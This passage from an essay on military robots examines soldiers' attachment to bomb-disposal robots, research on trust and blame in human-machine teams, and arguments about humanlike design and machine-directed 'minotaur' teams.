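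Rodriguez's run to Lucca is the hardest of these cases to set aside because it closely resembles the rescue Maurer imagines. Lucca was bleeding and would have died in pain, so Rodriguez would have had a reason to go even if another trained dog had been waiting at the base. That reason might not justify as much risk as saving a wounded Marine would. With a replacement ready, Torres has no such reason to run out for Joe.

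## How soldiers treat robots, and whether to build robots that invite attachment

Torres might run out for Joe anyway. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan grew fond of robots far simpler than Joe, and some mourned when a bomb destroyed one. Most of the evidence comes from bomb-disposal teams, who worked with robots every day and often survived because of them.

### Bomb-disposal teams and their robots

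Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists for her 2013 doctoral thesis at the University of Washington. The specialists steered their robots by remote control and knew they were machines. Many still gave a robot a name and a sex, and some felt sad as well as angry when they lost one. *Feeling with a robot* (Schömbs, Klein and Roesler, 2023) quotes one of them, whom Carpenter calls Brady. He named his robot Elly and coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while he worked the controls.

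The specialists told Carpenter that their feelings did not affect how they did their work. That may be true, but she had only their own accounts, and people are poor judges of whether affection made them hesitate. Interviews with 23 people also can't show how common such feelings are. But the interviews are good evidence that a robot can inspire affection without a face or a voice, since Elly was a small tracked vehicle with an arm.

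In *Requiem for a War Robot*, the anthropologist Roberto González (2022) reports that he heard stories of both strong affection and strong dislike for robots. One Marine described Johnny 5, a robot that had survived so many bombs that its team drew tattoos on it with marker pens. When a bomb finally destroyed it, each team member supposedly took home a tattooed piece. Another Marine's team had a robot that sped up for no reason and drove itself into ditches beside suspected bombs. The team eventually drove it over a pressure plate on purpose and blew it to pieces.

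The best-known story of pity for a robot comes from a 2007 Washington Post article by the journalist Joel Garreau. At a test site in the Arizona desert, a five-foot robot that looked like a stick insect was clearing mines by setting them off. Each explosion blew off a leg, but the robot got up and kept going, until it was dragging itself forward on its last leg. The physicist who had designed it was delighted, but the colonel in charge stopped the test. Hoijtink and Tröstl retell the scene in *For the Love of Robots* and give the colonel's reason as "This test is inhumane".

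Garreau got the story from the designer and did not name the colonel, so it is weak evidence about officers in general. Unlike the people Carpenter interviewed, the colonel had not spent months working with the robot, and it had not saved his life. He was probably reacting to the way it limped.

### How well the story of Boomer's funeral holds up

Boomer was a MARCbot, a remote-controlled robot that weighed about 30 pounds and looked like a large toy truck with a camera. According to González, soldiers and Marines buried it at Camp Taji, north of Baghdad, after a roadside bomb blew it apart. A bugle sounded "Taps", a soldier fired a 21-gun salute, and the troops gave the robot a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart. Danaher tells the same story in an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, and adds that Boomer's comrades felt they owed it a military send-off.

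The evidence for the story is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. It seems to go back to a soldier's comment on the website Reddit in 2013, which The Atlantic magazine then quoted. González describes the heat and the bugle but names nobody who was there. He also dates the medals to 2013, although US combat forces had left Iraq at the end of 2011 and did not return until 2014. 2013 is more likely the year the story spread. The 21-gun salute is also odd, because it is an artillery honour for heads of state, whereas at American military funerals a rifle party fires three volleys.

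The medals are the most doubtful part. The Army awards the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart through official orders, and its regulation provides only for people. None of these accounts mentions orders for Boomer. The team may well have pinned somebody's own medals on the wreck as a personal gesture. It is reasonable to believe that some soldiers buried a robot, but there is no good evidence that the United States decorated it.

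We also can't tell how serious the mourners were. Soldiers often joke about death, and a funeral for a robot that looks like a toy truck could have been a joke, a real farewell, or both.

### Affection as evidence

Even if the funeral took place exactly as González describes it and everyone there wept, it wouldn't follow that the mourners owed Boomer anything. A human operator steered Boomer, and nobody seriously thinks it had experiences. The mourners would have been right that it had saved lives, and their grief would have been real, but neither fact would mean that anything had gone badly for Boomer.

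Presumably neither Johnny 5 nor the robot that kept driving into ditches could feel anything. One team loved Johnny 5 and the other loathed its robot mainly because Johnny 5 worked and the other machine didn't. People also grow attached to robot vacuums at home. Schömbs and colleagues cite an owner who could not imagine life without one and called it "my BABY".

We can learn something about the soldiers from their attachment, though. Brady's robot went up to bombs that he would otherwise have had to approach himself, so his fondness for it may have been partly relief. Attachment can also create indirect duties. If an officer had thrown Johnny 5's remains in a skip while the team watched, he would have treated the team badly. Soldiers who grow fond of a wheeled robot with a camera will surely grow fond of one like Joe that asks how they slept, so anyone who plans to give a squad such a robot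 should take these stories as a warning.

Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, uses a psychological theory to explain why soldiers might see human qualities in robots. According to the theory, people see human qualities in a thing mostly when ideas about people come readily to mind, when they badly need to predict what the thing will do, and when they lack company. Soldiers far from home who depend on a machine are likely to meet all three conditions. Johnson acknowledges that much of his discussion is speculative because few public studies have looked at soldiers.

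Hoijtink and Tröstl are troubled that such stories leave out local people, whose deaths drones kept at a distance while soldiers pitied robots. They think affection for robots helps make war bearable and therefore possible. Johnson similarly fears that soldiers may come to care more about machine teammates than about human enemies. He concedes that soldiers may already care more about human teammates than about enemies, but that is much easier to defend than putting a machine first. None of them offers evidence that soldiers who love robots care less about civilians. Danaher suggests in his IEET essay that treating robots as more than objects might instead train people to care about one another.

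### Trust in experiments and surveys

A soldier can be fond of a robot without trusting it, and vice versa. Researchers have studied trust more systematically than affection, but mostly with civilians.

You and Robert (2019), in *Trusting Robots in Teams*, put 108 people into 54 teams, each with two people and two remote-controlled Lego robots. Each team had to move five small water bottles as fast as possible. The first robot carried the bottles halfway, and the second carried them the rest of the way. Some participants assembled their own robots beforehand. Some chose a team name and wore matching jerseys, with infant-sized ones for the robots.

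People who had built their robots trusted them more, at 2.76 on a five-point scale compared with 2.42 for people who had not. The jerseys and names raised trust between the humans from 3.61 to 3.98, but raised trust in the robots only when people had also built them. Teams that trusted their robots more were faster. Teams whose human members trusted each other more were more satisfied, but not significantly faster.

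You and Robert conclude that trust in robots improves performance. But participants rated their trust after hearing their times, so doing well may have led pairs to trust the robots more instead. The robots also made no decisions of their own, so trusting them partly meant trusting whoever held the remote control.

Gall and Stanton tested whether people take a machine's advice in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024). They recruited adults through Facebook, and 31 completed the experiment. In a simple air-traffic game, participants guided aircraft past a danger zone while an artificial teammate recommended routes. The teammate appeared either as a human figure that spoke a greeting or as a silent machine. It also wore one, two or three stars to show its rank, and every participant had a rank of two stars.

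All the versions had the same error rates, but the odds that participants would accept the advice were about a third lower when it came from the machine-like version. This is a small case of misplaced trust, because the human figure's advice was no more accurate. Participants also accepted more advice from one-star teammates than from three-star ones, but that result is shaky because the stars may not have conveyed rank. When Gall and Stanton asked whether each teammate was a leader or a follower, the answers hardly differed.

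A humanlike appearance may also make trust harder to lose. Gall and Stanton describe an experiment by Ewart de Visser and colleagues in which people at first trusted a humanlike agent less than a plain computer. But their trust in the humanlike agent fell less when it performed poorly. Soldiers in a squad could therefore keep relying on Joe for some time after its judgment begins to fail.

In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine scenarios about a war with a major power, with varying features of a new AI system, and rated how much they would trust the system as a partner. The officers trusted it more if it was precise, if humans supervised it, if its task was not lethal, and if its use complied with international law. Nearly 500 officer cadets took the survey a month later. They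 trusted the system more than the officers did and tolerated more errors in identifying targets, particularly if the system contributed a lot to the mission.

Lushenko says the officers he surveyed do not represent the US military as a whole. They were also judging imaginary systems on paper, by much the same standards they might apply to any other weapon. The survey can't establish whether they would keep to those standards with a machine that had joked with them for a year. Newer research does little to answer this, since few of the studies Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed concerned the military.

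### Who gets the blame

After each round of the air-traffic game, Gall and Stanton asked participants how much they blamed their teammate for the team's performance. A humanlike teammate with three stars got more blame than one with a single star, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. In the hard rounds, a humanlike teammate with one star got less blame than a machine-like one of the same rank. These differences are weak evidence, given the doubts about the stars, but they suggest that blame depends partly on how a machine is presented.

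Gall and Stanton discuss two older experiments on robot supervisors. When a joint task failed, people who had worked with a robot supervisor blamed the robot more, and themselves less, than those who had worked with a robot peer or subordinate.

Pilots who expect to lead a machine may react differently. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as something like parents to a machine teammate that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might keep trusting it even if it acted unethically. If it did so after they thought it had matured, they would probably trust it less. They would then want to understand how it had reached its decision, though they doubted they could, and to see some sign that it was improving.

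The pilots were talking about future teammates, so we don't know whether they would accept blame after a real disaster. Their patience could also be dangerous, because a pilot who forgives a machine that is still learning may keep flying with one that the air force ought to ground.

Johnson fears people will use a humanlike machine as a scapegoat when it malfunctions. The law can limit this by holding commanders responsible for how they use the machine. But a soldier's private sense of responsibility matters too, because it affects what he does before anything goes wrong. If Torres thinks Joe will decide about the man on the stairs, Torres may look less carefully himself.

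### The case for robots that soldiers can read

Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021) argue in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams* that armies should give robots humanlike features. They start from how soldiers coordinate in a fight. Soldiers have no time to read a screen, but they can see what another soldier is about to do from his posture, gaze or pace. People read machines in the same way, often without meaning to. An experienced driver can tell what another driver intends from the way the car moves, even though the car itself has no intentions.

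Soldiers driving in a convoy with unmanned trucks might misjudge them if the trucks' movements gave no hint of what they would do next. Cappuccio and colleagues expect that soldiers could adjust to the trucks more quickly if designers made them give the same small signs as human drivers. If a robot also understood gestures and followed a soldier's gaze, the soldier could direct it with little training while attending to other things. The researchers expect these advantages in "hot" situations such as combat, but hardly at all in "cold" ones such as planning at a desk.

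Cappuccio and colleagues also separate what a soldier believes about a robot from how he reacts to it. Torres may be certain that Joe feels nothing and still wince when it falls. They think such reactions come from the same quick social intelligence that lets him work with other people. Unlike Maurer, they therefore think that attachment to a robot need not be irrational.

Cappuccio and colleagues call the evidence that attachment leads to risky behaviour scarce and anecdotal, and Johnson agrees that it is anecdotal. This is fair, but the evidence for the benefits is thin too. Cappuccio and colleagues admit that there is little research on whether a lack of humanlike signals harms a mixed convoy, and they rely instead on common sense and the experience of car designers. They also point to software tested by the Australian armed forces, in which humanlike characters on a screen gave troops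 information during complex operations. The developers evidently expected these characters to work better than text and graphs, but that doesn't show that the characters did.

Much of the benefit doesn't depend on making the robot likeable. Joe could turn its head towards a doorway before going in, and point at a threat, without a name or a sense of humour. An army that built such a robot could keep most of the coordination and avoid some of the attachment, but not all of it, since soldiers became fond of Elly and Johnny 5 even though the designers hadn't tried to make them likeable.

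Movements that people can read can also mislead them. If Joe lowers its rifle when a man raises his hands, Torres will naturally assume it has recognised a surrender, when it may only have lost track of its target.

Designers may have less influence over sympathy for robots than we might expect. Schömbs and colleagues ran an online experiment in which a robot on video gave people instructions for a task, and analysed results from 180 participants. Half saw Pepper, which has a head and arms, and half saw Panda, an industrial robot arm. Some read a friendly description of the robot as "Charlie", who had lived in the laboratory for years and enjoyed playing board games with his robot friends, while others read only technical details. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition or a guestbook for the robot, or leave.

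Neither the humanlike body nor the friendly description significantly changed what people did or how much empathy they reported. People's general tendency to see human qualities in things seemed to matter more, though Schömbs and colleagues found this only in an exploratory analysis. A short task with a robot on video is weak evidence of how soldiers would treat a robot after a year on patrol with it, and other results conflict with these. In an earlier experiment that the researchers discuss, people were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save a group of humans if they had read a humanlike description of it.

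### Training soldiers to abandon a robot

The most serious danger of attachment is that a soldier could die trying to save a robot. Cappuccio and colleagues mention a soldier who risked his life to save a robot from enemy fire. They don't explain why, and he may have thought his team needed the robot. Hoijtink and Tröstl cite Kate Darling's worry that soldiers will extend the motto "leave no man behind" to robots, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots into danger. Cappuccio and colleagues reply that monitoring and training could easily counter inappropriate attachment, but they don't describe any trial of such training.

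This reply is harder to accept for anyone who shares Maurer's fear that soldiers will become mechanical. Suppose an army gives a squad a robot that chats with them and bandages their wounds, then drills them to leave it in the street without hesitation. The soldiers would be practising indifference towards something that looks and sounds like a comrade in trouble, and the habit might carry over to people.

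Like Darling's argument about cruelty, this fear depends on an unproven claim about how habits spread. If the claim is true, though, it counts against building Joe. Soldiers who abandon a plain machine on tracks are not practicing anything they might later do to Torres. An army that wants soldiers to give up robots easily should therefore build robots that don't resemble comrades, rather than build ones that do and train soldiers not to care.

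### Friendship and privacy in the squad

A likeable robot could also weaken the bonds between soldiers. In his IEET essay, Danaher considers the objection that people who get used to easy, one-sided relationships with robots will become shallower friends to other people. He thinks robots could just as well improve human friendships, for example by helping a person who depends on a friend, so that the friendship becomes more equal. Joe might carry the pack of a soldier with an injured knee, so that the soldier didn't feel like a burden to Torres.

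The Lego experiment slightly supports Danaher. You and Robert found that people who had built their robots trusted them more without trusting their human partners any less. But those teams worked together for about half an hour, while a lonely private could spend months confiding in Joe instead of Torres.

What he tells Joe would not be private, because Joe transmits what it hears. Soldiers who kept this in mind would probably talk less about their fears and mistakes, and such talk helps hold a squad together. A friendly manner makes the problem worse, because it encourages soldiers to share things they wouldn't tell a surveillance drone, such as details of their marriages. And if an officer repeated something a soldier had told Joe, the soldier might wrongly suspect Torres of passing it on.

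An army could program Joe to erase private conversations after a day and transmit only what the mission required. But recordings also help expose crimes like Steven Green's, and a rule that keeps complaints about a lieutenant private could also conceal plans for a murder. A reasonable compromise might be to store all patrol recordings where the squad can't delete them, switch off recording at base, and tell the soldiers exactly when Joe is recording.

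### The word "teammate" and the United Nations principle

In 2019, a United Nations group of government experts, which meets under a treaty on conventional weapons, adopted eleven principles on autonomous weapons, including one against anthropomorphising them. That principle applies to officials who draw up policy, and doesn't forbid engineers to give a robot a face or soldiers to give it a name like Elly. It makes most sense as a precaution against the excuse that a weapon "decided" to kill someone and so no human is responsible.

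Governments had already accepted the principle as guidance before the talks of 2026, but it is not legally binding. Since 2024 the group has had a mandate to formulate elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, building on its earlier conclusions. It is due to report to a review conference of the treaty's members in November 2026.

Armed forces and arms companies often use warmer language. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, quote a Pentagon roadmap that stresses "human-machine teaming". They also mention the Loyal Wingman, now called the Ghost Bat, a drone that Boeing developed with the Australian air force to fly beside piloted jets. "Teaming" can be a harmless term for dividing up work. "Loyal" goes further, because it suggests a choice to stay, which the drone, like Joe, doesn't have.

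There is some evidence that what a machine is called affects how readily people blame it. Gall and Stanton describe a study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who asked people about a military strike that might kill a child. In the study, 72 per cent were comfortable making moral judgments about an AI agent that faced the decision, but only 51 per cent were comfortable blaming an autonomous drone. If people blame a machine more readily when it has a grander name, a defence ministry that wants its commanders to remain answerable should give its machines plain names.

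### When the machine gives the orders

Maurer imagined a robot that takes orders from soldiers, but Sparrow and Henschke predict that the machine will often be in charge. Military thinkers like to compare a team of humans and machines to a centaur, in which a human head directs a powerful body. Sparrow and Henschke expect more minotaurs, which have the head of a bull on the body of a man. In these teams, a machine chooses the goals and the humans carry them out.

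Their main reason is that artificial intelligence has advanced faster than robot bodies. When they wrote in 2023, software could already combine information from drones, satellites and helmet cameras to identify targets, while robots had trouble with mud, snow and cluttered buildings. Amazon's warehouses show how such a team works. Workers there use software to find out which product to collect and where it is. The software stores goods wherever that saves time, not in fixed places, so the workers could not find them without it.

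Soldiers in an infantry squad could gradually come to treat an AI system's advice as orders. The US Army was developing a headset to show soldiers tactical information, and had asked companies about adding AI that detects targets and helps plan missions. At first such a system would only advise. But people tend to defer to a machine that is usually right, and this one might have more information about the battlefield than anyone on the ground. A soldier who ignored its warning would also be endangering the rest of the squad.

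If this forecast is right, a machine like Joe is unlikely, because it has an excellent body. The humanoids that armies are testing in 2026 don't, so a squad could well receive something like Joe's mind first, as a voice in the soldiers' helmets. The machine would then choose the house, while Torres carried the rifle, climbed the stairs and got shot. Torres would be much closer to being a tool than the machine would, so he would have little reason to wonder whether to treat it as one.

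Sparrow and Henschke think there is a strong moral case for minotaurs because they could win battles, expose soldiers to less danger and stop them from shooting their own side. Kant's rule against treating people merely as means counts against minotaurs, since it is hard to see how a machine could show people the respect he demanded. Another objection comes from the republican idea that people are unfree when they live under someone's arbitrary power. A machine's power over soldiers seems arbitrary because the machine can't take part in giving and weighing reasons.

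They point out that human generals also send soldiers to die for larger purposes, and that soldiers arguably consent to this when they enlist. They still find it hard to avoid the sense that a machine should not have the authority to send people to their deaths, because humans are valuable in a way that machines are not.

Whether Torres would be the machine's instrument depends on whose goals it was pursuing. If officers chose the mission and the software only worked out how to carry it out, he would be the officers' instrument, as soldiers have always been, and the machine would be their tool for directing him. Sparrow and Henschke accept that a team can look like a minotaur up close and like a centaur once we include the humans who command it. But this is not very reassuring if the officers approve whatever the software proposes. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that this already happens with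 some automated guns that shoot down incoming missiles and shells, because their operators are unlikely to overrule them.

They expect the law to hold some human further up the chain of command responsible for what a minotaur does. That might give grieving parents someone to blame, but it wouldn't determine how responsible the soldiers would feel. In the experiments with robot supervisors, people took less of the blame for failures, but they had only failed at a laboratory task, whereas Torres might have shot someone.
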